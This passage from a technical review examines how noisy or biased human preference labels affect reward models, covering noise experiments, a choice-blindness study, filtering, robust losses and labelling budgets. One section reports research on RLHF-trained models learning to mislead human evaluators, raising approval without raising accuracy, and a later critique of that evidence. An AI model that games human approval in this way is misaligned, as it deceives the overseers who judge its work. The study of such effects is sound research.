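Natural datasets contain milder skews. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one response had a list structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. People and reward models then compared new pairs that differed mainly in one such trait. Reward models trained on the collection disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs.

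Part of this apparently large amplification of a 54.4% skew comes from counting wins. A 54.4% preference implies a margin of only 0.18, but when two responses are otherwise equal, a bonus of 0.18 decides the winner every time. The size of the bonus would better indicate how strongly later training will push in that direction.

### Experiments with noise rates

In an early controlled test, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) treated a large reward model as the source of correct labels, corrupted between 5% and 50% of those labels, and trained a small language model with DPO. Below 30% noise, each additional ten points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise.

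Random label flips would produce a curve of this shape. Raising the noise from 10% to 20% multiplies the number of labels needed for a given precision by 1.8, while raising it from 30% to 40% multiplies that number by 4.

The team compared three kinds of noise: uniform flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and random errors in the scores behind the labels. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, and the team concluded that the harm depends on the rate rather than the type of noise. But none of the three consistently favoured responses with a particular trait, so the conclusion does not extend to errors that do.

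Later work has found a similar tolerance for random noise in reward models. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with half its labels replaced at random scored 75.7% on RewardBench, compared with 53.2% when all were random. A random label identifies the right response about half the time, so replacing 50% of the labels resembles flipping 25%. Accuracy fell least on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat.

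Real noise rates are harder to establish. Gao, Alon and Metzler put them at 20–40%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports estimates of up to nearly 50% for some public datasets. These estimates usually count disagreement with a reference as error, so they include some differences of taste.

### The choice-blindness study

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their recorded preference is swapped. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page, described it as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then after the swap praised the inaccurate one as "specific and accurate".

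The study suggests that asking annotators to justify their choices will not catch recording errors. It does not show that 91% of the original choices were unreliable, because the swap came after the choice. Participants saw only one response on the second page, and they were counted as noticing the swap only if they explicitly wrote that something was wrong. About 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation.

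Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If they and the original annotators were equally accurate and made errors independently, each group was right about 67% of the time.

Wu then trained reward models on Anthropic's early preference data after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average reward margin halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were reversed for one with 2 billion. The formula for random flips gives similar values, 25% for a pair close to 50–50 and 19% for a 90–10 pair.

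Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's ordinary accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% reversed, then fell to chance at 50%. This is expected, because random flips shrink margins without changing their sign. A developer who monitors only accuracy can therefore overlook a large loss of signal. Random noise also made the model rely more on response length, a surface feature. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% of the labels reversed.

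Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses and judged the picks with the model trained on unaltered labels. With half of the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones. The scores the reward model gave its picks still rose as the number of candidates grew. This rise is inevitable because the highest of 64 scores is never lower than the highest of the first 32.

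The effect on the reward model depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins (the easy pairs) or the 30% with the smallest (the hard pairs). Reversing the easy pairs changed the reward model's choice on 23% of test pairs, while reversing the hard ones changed it on 40%, almost as many as reversing half of all labels at random. Reversing every hard pair makes those labels consistently wrong, as happens after many votes on items that annotators label correctly less than half the time. But the result is still surprising, because a wrong label produces the largest gradient on a pair that the model would otherwise judge correctly with confidence, so someone should replicate it before developers rely on it.

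### Models that mislead their evaluators

If annotators reward convincing answers, correct or not, training could make the model better at convincing people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to check the output under time limits. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but accuracy hardly improved. People also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 on the programs.

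In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. The training pipeline had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. When the researchers supplied the full text and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it.

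Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. The shortened stories may not be the whole explanation, because even when the researchers shortened the stories again, the newer model did not become less accurate during training, but learned very little. They still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the original figures are no longer good evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

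The dispute clarifies when to expect the problem. A reward model that isn't given the story can judge only how convincing an answer sounds, like an annotator who never opens a citation. When the evidence was available, honest, accurate answers were the easier way to earn reward.

The direction of a judge's mistakes also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. They gave weak AI judges an independent critique of each answer. In three of five model pairings, this cut wrongful approvals by 7 to 10 points with little change in wrongful rejections. The critique did not help when the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. In pairwise training, the two mistakes occur together, because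 a wrong label raises the score of the worse response and lowers the score of the better one.

### The evaluation trap

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs set aside from its training dataset. If the same kind of annotators labelled the test pairs, the test contains the same errors as the training data.

The table gives the measured accuracy of two hypothetical reward models on the dataset with polish-linked errors. The first always picks the better response. The second picks the more polished response when the responses differ in polish, and the better one otherwise, so its true accuracy is 70%.

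| Test labels | Model that is always right | Model that follows polish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 64.5% | 70.5% |
| Majority of 5 | 72.3% | 83.2% |
| Unlimited votes | 70.0% | 100% |

The biased model scores higher in every case, and collecting more votes per test pair widens its lead from 6 points to 30. A developer who used this test to compare aggregation methods would choose the one that produced the most biased reward model.

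Random errors in the test labels are a milder problem, but they hide real differences in accuracy. If 30% of the test labels are wrong at random, measured accuracy falls by only two points when true accuracy falls by five. This may partly explain why accuracy changed so little in Wu's experiment, where the test labels came from the same noisy dataset.

Even when the test labels are correct, a reward model's accuracy imperfectly predicts the trained language model's quality. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, and used each in turn as the standard for judging the others. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting quality was 0.75 for picking the best of several responses and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes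 produced language models of quite different quality. Testing on more responses per prompt strengthened the correlation.

To avoid this problem, a developer needs answers that do not come from the same votes. Response pairs that differ in only one trait, such as those in *From Lists to Emojis*, also help, because an unbiased model should show no preference between them.

### Dropping or down-weighting contested pairs

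Gao, Alon and Metzler found that discarding the pairs on which annotators disagree removes some kinds of noise but not others. When errors were more common on close pairs, keeping only pairs with a large quality gap improved the trained model, even though the filter removed over half of the data. The filter did not help when label flips were equally common on close and clear pairs, and the strictest filters hurt because too little data remained. The filter used scores from the model that defined the correct labels. Developers don't have such scores in practice, so their filters would probably do worse.

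Gao, Li and colleagues make the strongest recent case for filtering in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025). They trained reference models on one half of the data and measured the loss on each pair in the other half, treating a high loss as a sign of difficulty. They then dropped the hardest half of UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels, and trained with DPO on the rest. This raised Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 12.5% to 28.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. After correction for response length, the gains were 12 and 7 points.

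The researchers argue that the difficult pairs were labelled correctly but were too hard for the model. Larger models did benefit from more of these pairs, as the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Their other argument is weaker. They reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs and saw no improvement, so most of those labels can't have been wrong. But the labels could still have been close to random, since reversing random labels leaves half of them wrong.

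A high loss can also mark a correct label that contradicts a common bias. In the dataset with polish-linked errors, a well-calibrated reference model would give these losses to labels based on one vote:

| Pair and label | Share of dataset | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pair, wrong label | 17.5% | 1.39 |
| Hard pair, correct label | 12.0% | 0.92 |
| Hard pair, wrong label | 18.0% | 0.51 |
| Easy pair, correct label | 52.5% | 0.29 |

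Dropping the 29.5% of labels with the highest loss reduces the error rate from 35.5% to 25.5%. But it also removes every correct label on a hard pair, so the remaining data always labels the more polished response as preferred. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses, and this could be part of the reason.

Filtering by agreement has a similar weakness because it keeps the mistakes annotators make unanimously. Giving contested pairs less weight, as RGPO does, preserves more of the hard cases' influence than filtering does, but it leaves the unanimous mistakes at nearly full weight. Removing a suspect format does not reliably help either. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), deleting all the format-biased pairs only partly removed the reward model's bias and substantially lowered its RewardBench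 score.

Hard pairs can still be useful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) confirms that ordinary DPO learns less from pairs with small quality gaps, but argues for changing how training uses them instead of throwing them away.

Another option is to spend more effort on the labels. For *OSReward* (2026), Sun, Cheng and colleagues had three annotators judge whether AI agents had completed computer tasks. When the annotators disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the record together and decided the label by discussion. These disputed cases made up most of a hard test set of 284 records, on which the best AI judge scored below 70% and the average judge 52%. Dropping them would have made the judges look much more reliable. The process took about 800 hours for 1,019 records. The senior reviewers did not check unanimous verdicts, so errors that all three annotators shared could survive.

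### Robust losses

Robust losses keep every pair and adjust the training formula for an assumed pattern of errors. The two simplest assume that a fraction ε of labels is wrong, at random and equally often on every kind of pair. One is label smoothing, which DPO researchers call cDPO. The other is rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024. If L(A, B) is the ordinary loss for a label that prefers A to B, rDPO uses

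((1 − ε) × L(A, B) − ε × L(B, A)) / (1 − 2ε)

Smoothing adds a share of the loss for the opposite label, which pulls margins towards zero when random flips have already shrunk them. rDPO subtracts a share of that loss instead, which reverses the shrinkage caused by the flips. If 20% of labels are random flips, a 90% preference appears as 74% in the data, and rDPO with ε = 0.2 restores it to 90% on average. rDPO also increases variance, because its formula magnifies chance fluctuations along with the signal.

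Neither loss corrects feature-linked errors. The next table shows the results of using each loss with ε = 0.2 on the dataset with polish-linked errors and one vote per pair. Margins are for the better response over the worse one.

| Loss | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.10 | −0.41 |
| Label smoothing | 0.62 | −0.24 |
| rDPO | 2.40 | −0.69 |

Smoothing makes the model less confident in the polished response, but the model still ranks it first. rDPO makes the mistake worse because it treats the 60% vote for the polished response as a stronger preference weakened by noise.

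Smoothing did little even for ordinary DPO in experiments by Gao, Li and colleagues. It raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 12.5% to 12.7% and lowered Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 14.8%. They assumed each label was right with probability 0.6, which may have been far too pessimistic for that dataset.

More flexible methods let the error rate vary, but they need other assumptions. RE-PO, for example, relies on the language model's own predictions, which may share the annotators' bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) adds a term to the reward for each annotator's bias towards a feature, such as length. This suits a dataset in which only some annotators favour long responses. If all annotators favour them equally, researchers cannot tell by comparing annotators whether length is a bias or a genuine preference.

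A developer who suspects a trait can restrict what the reward model learns about it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from scores on named criteria. The AI labeller had followed a constitution that discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The paper proposes forcing such weights to have the intended sign. This works only for traits among the named criteria. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another, so a language model that can no longer earn reward with length may turn to formatting or flattery.

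## Repeated labels or more pairs

A developer with a budget for a fixed number of judgements can ask several people about each pair, or ask one person about each of many more pairs. If annotators' errors are random and new pairs cost little, labelling more pairs once is usually better. Neither option corrects errors that most annotators share, so a developer may gain more by improving each judgement.

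### A budget of 10,000 judgements

Suppose annotators are right 60% of the time and the developer can pay for 10,000 judgements. These could cover 10,000 pairs once each or 2,000 pairs five times each.

If labels flip at random, a label with accuracy p carries roughly as much signal as (2p − 1)² perfectly accurate labels. At p = 0.60 this is 0.04, so 10,000 single labels are worth about 400 perfect ones. A majority of five such labels is right 68.3% of the time, so 2,000 majority labels, at 0.133 each, are worth about 267.

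Averaging the five votes instead of taking the majority recovers most of the loss. Five votes on one pair are worth slightly less than five votes on different pairs, because votes on the same pair tend to agree. If each response is equally likely to be the better one, the correlation between two people's choices is also (2p − 1)², or 0.04. The effective number of votes per pair is then 5/(1 + 4 × 0.04), or 4.3, which makes the 2,000 pairs worth about 345 perfect labels. The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies.

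| Annotator accuracy (p) | 10,000 pairs, one vote | 2,000 pairs, majority of 5 | 2,000 pairs, average of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 69 | 96 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 267 | 345 |
| 0.75 | 2,500 | 1,258 | 1,250 |
| 0.90 | 6,400 | 1,932 | 1,798 |

Single labels do better in every row, and by the widest margin when annotators are accurate, because extra votes then have few errors to correct. Averaging the votes stops beating majority vote once p reaches about 0.75. At that accuracy, the majority in a 4–1 vote is right 96% of the time, so a soft label of 0.8 is too low.

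These figures are based on the assumptions that errors are random, that annotators beat chance on every pair, that the reward model can average out errors across similar pairs and that pairs cost nothing. In practice, the developer has to find a prompt and generate two responses for each pair. At p = 0.60, five-vote majorities become more cost-effective than single votes once preparing a pair costs more than about 70% as much as one vote. For averaged votes, the threshold is about 20%.

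### Experiments on labelling twice

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, made an early case for repeated labels. They added random errors to the labels of 12 standard datasets and trained decision trees on them. In one experiment with 60% accurate labels and 100 starting examples, relabelling those examples helped more than labelling new ones, even though the new examples themselves were free. With 80% accurate labels and 50 starting examples, labelling new examples helped more.

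The team also tested a setting in which preparing an example cost three times as much as labelling it. At 60% accuracy, majority labels from five votes beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Keeping all the votes did at least as well as taking the majority, but had no advantage at 80% accuracy, which fits the table above.

The type of model may explain why the result with free examples does not match the table. A decision tree splits its data into smaller and smaller groups, which leaves few examples in each group to average out the errors. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman that found the opposite when fine-tuning language models with realistic label noise, a setting closer to reward model training.

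Dorner and Hardt studied a different task, finding the more accurate of two classifiers with a limited number of test labels. They proved that one label per item is best when the budget is large enough. Taking the majority of three votes multiplies a label's edge over chance, 2p − 1, by at most 1.5, while using those votes to label three times as many items improves precision by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. For smaller budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and single labels were consistently best.

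The theorem requires annotators to beat chance on every item, and its conclusion can fail if label errors favour the worse classifier. Suppose two reward models disagree on 100 test pairs, and the better one is right on 60. If single labels are 70% accurate on those 60 pairs and 95% accurate on the other 40, the better model gains a net 24 points on the first group and loses a net 36 on the second, so it looks worse. If each label is instead the majority of nine independent votes, the better model gains about 48 points and loses about 40, so it looks better. On pairs where annotators are right less than half the time, extra votes can make the comparison more misleading.

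Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, simulated a similar choice for comparing two text generators. They collected labels until they could identify the better generator with 99.9% confidence. In the easiest setting, this took 338 labels on average with one worker per comparison and 722 with five. Asking two workers, and a third only if they disagreed, took 461. If workers' errors were independent, using five workers would take only about 1.5 times as many labels as using one, so the simulation probably overstates the advantage of using one.

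Their crowdsourced data had the same pattern. In one test with two fairly similar generators, reaching a decision took 281 judgements on average with single labels and 668 with majorities of five. In another run of the test, however, 20% of attempts with single labels used up all 500 sentence pairs without reaching a decision. Developers can therefore label more pairs instead of collecting more votes per pair only if they have enough pairs.

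#### A test with reward models

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing engaging chatbots, directly tested repeated labels for reward models. Three annotators judged each pair from a sample of user traffic. Two types of reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair matched the annotators' verdict on 71.0% and 72.5% of the test pairs where annotators agreed. Models trained on all the individual labels scored 70.6% and 72.1%, so the extra labels brought no gain. The experiment did not use the saved judgements to label new pairs, so it does not show how much new pairs would have helped.

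The paper nevertheless concludes that test sets need several reviews per pair. On test pairs with a single label, trained models scored nearly the same as untrained ones. The apparent conflict with Dorner and Hardt's theorem may arise because the two tests did not cost the same. The trained models scored about 10 points above chance on single-label pairs and about 21 points above on pairs whose annotators agreed. If differences between models also double, each agreed pair is as informative as about four single-label pairs. But each agreed pair requires at least three judgements, before counting the pairs that the developer discards because annotators disagreed. For the same money, the two tests may therefore be about equally sensitive.

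Pairs on which annotators agree have a clearer advantage for measuring a model's actual accuracy, because they contain fewer random errors. But this set leaves out pairs that are hard to judge and keeps any mistakes the annotators share.

### What repeated votes add

One label per pair cannot show whether annotators are 60% accurate on every pair, or very accurate on some pairs and below chance on others. Repeated votes can help distinguish these cases and identify contested pairs. They also supply the overlapping judgements that Dawid-Skene needs to estimate each annotator's reliability.

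Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels for a small sample before the main project. If the developer uses 1,000 of the 10,000 judgements to get five votes on each of 200 pairs and averages those votes, the total signal at p = 0.60 falls only from 400 to about 394. The developer could then estimate the agreement rate to within two or three percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish guessing on every pair (50% agreement) from the earlier mix of easy and misleading pairs (62.5%). The developer would still need items with known answers to find out which pairs mislead people.

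The developer can also stop collecting votes on a pair once one answer leads by a set number of votes. At p = 0.75, stopping at a lead of two gives 90% accuracy with 3.2 votes on average, whereas a fixed panel needs five votes for the same accuracy. At p = 0.60, a lead of six gives 92% accuracy but takes about 25 votes on average. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested a similar rule in simulations with labellers of known accuracy. With that rule, the same budget covered roughly 23% more items in one setting and 50% more in another.

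Sheng and colleagues found that when the developer doesn't know annotators' accuracy, sending the most evenly split pairs for more votes is counterproductive. If each vote has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a 600–400 vote is almost certainly right, while a 3–0 vote is still wrong 23% of the time. Their first rule repeatedly selected the same few examples with mixed votes and never rechecked wrong labels that a few annotators had agreed on. A better rule combined the split, the number of votes and the trained model's uncertainty. At 60% label accuracy, it raised the trees' average accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when every example got the same number of extra labels.

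### Which new pairs to label

Two studies favour new pairs whose items are similar in quality. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated comparisons between 100 items with hidden scores. A method that matched items with similar estimated scores needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to produce better estimates. The reduction would probably be smaller for reward models, since each response in a preference dataset often appears in only one comparison.

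Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested ways to choose which pairs to label for DPO. They generated eight responses per prompt and selected pairs using the language model's own predicted reward margins. Labelling the pairs with the smallest margins improved the model more than labelling random pairs, and labelling those with the largest margins did worst.

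These results are compatible with the budget example, in which near-chance judgements carry the least signal, because the two approaches measure different things. If people's votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the information a vote gives about the size of a margin is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. But if people are near 50% because they cannot see a flaw, their votes reveal little about which response is better.

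Neither study tested that second case. The simulated voters followed a known formula, and Yang and colleagues used a reward model as the labeller, so its labels were correct by definition, even on close pairs. With human annotators, a label on a close pair (p = 0.55) would give only 1/25 as much signal about which response is better as a label on a clear pair (p = 0.75). The close pair could still be worth labelling if it covers something the reward model has not learned, but the developer would probably need a more careful annotator.

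### A better question

Changing the question can make a judgement easier for the same annotators. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) asked six annotators with postgraduate degrees to judge visual flaws in images generated by three AI models from 30 prompts. When annotators rated each image from 1 to 5, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was only 0.39. On 62.2% of the images, at least two ratings differed by two or more points.

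The same people then marked the flawed regions with a digital brush, and the team used the marked share of the image as the score. Alpha rose to 0.82. Agreement was stable with four annotators, whereas the 1-to-5 ratings were still unstable with six. For this task, changing the question improved reliability more than adding annotators did.

Large disagreements also fell from 62.2% to 0%, but that figure is less informative because two annotators now had to differ by at least 40% of the image's area to count as strongly disagreeing. In the paper's later comparison of four image generators, annotators marked less than 1% of the area on average, so such a gap was almost impossible. Area is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a sixth finger may bother people more than a slightly distorted background that covers more pixels.

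Eldesokey and colleagues found smaller gains on other tasks. For text inside images, alpha was 0.63 when annotators gave one yes-or-no verdict, 0.81 when they rated it from 1 to 5, and 0.89 when they checked each word. For landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time. Showing them three reference images reduced that share to 2.5% and raised alpha from 0.47 to 0.57. Replacing the yes-or-no question with a graded rating raised alpha further, to 0.64.

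A developer could use the same approach for written responses by asking annotators to mark false statements or open each citation before choosing the better response. Annotators can agree and still be wrong, so the developer should test the new question on items with known answers.

### Better judges for hard pairs

By the same measure of signal, one judgement from an expert who is right 95% of the time is worth about 20 from crowdworkers who are right 60% of the time, or 81 if they are right 55% of the time. If an expert costs ten times as much as a crowdworker, the expert provides more signal for the money whenever crowd accuracy is below about 64%.

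The size of the budget matters too. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared high-quality labels at $1 each with weak ones at $0.10 on five yes-or-no tasks. For budgets up to $64, buying only weak labels worked best because the money would have bought too few high-quality ones. A mix was best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only high-quality labels was best above that.

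A developer can save money by sending only some pairs to better judges. Researchers could study this with MultiPref, which used both crowdworkers and experts. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the experts as having a graduate degree in the relevant field. In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI labels all the pairs and a reward model trains on those labels. People then label the pairs where the reward model scores the AI's choice only slightly above the other response, or below it, since these are more likely to be hard or mislabelled. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies a similar idea while the language model is training. The reward model scores most responses, and a slower, more accurate AI judge handles the uncertain cases.

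Both methods can miss mistakes that the first judge makes with confidence. Suppose three annotators judge every pair in the earlier dataset with polish-linked errors, and an expert with 95% accuracy decides the pairs on which they disagree. The expert then has to judge 61% of the pairs, and 10.6% of all labels are still wrong. On the hard pairs, where the worse response is more polished, 25% of the labels are wrong, mostly because all three annotators chose the worse response.

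If the developer instead sends the expert every pair in which one response is more polished, the expert judges only 30% of the pairs. The overall error rate is slightly higher, at 12.4%, but only 5% of the labels on hard pairs are wrong. This plan takes half as much expert time and removes most of the errors in favor of the more polished response. It works only if the developer already suspects that polish is the problem.

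#### Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) tested quantity and quality on a much larger scale. A reward model trained on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did no better than one trained on a small, carefully checked starting set. If the additional labels had contained only random errors, even 55% accuracy would have made them as useful as about 120,000 perfect labels. That they didn't help suggests the errors were systematic or the pairs added little new information. The 12 million pairs came from public datasets without human labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about human votes.

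Adding more curated data did improve the model. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed improved the model further, which suggests that more than half of the original labels on those pairs were wrong.

Liu and colleagues then compared three ways for the same annotators to check pairs. The starting model averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks.

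| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The annotators checked a different batch of pairs under each condition, and models trained on the unchecked batches already differed by up to 0.6 points. The first gain could therefore be noise, but the third is too large for that. Under the full procedure, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI assistant run any code. Unlike extra votes, these checks can raise p above one half on pairs that would otherwise mislead most people. They also take longer, so a fair comparison would give the quicker methods enough extra pairs to take the same number of hours.
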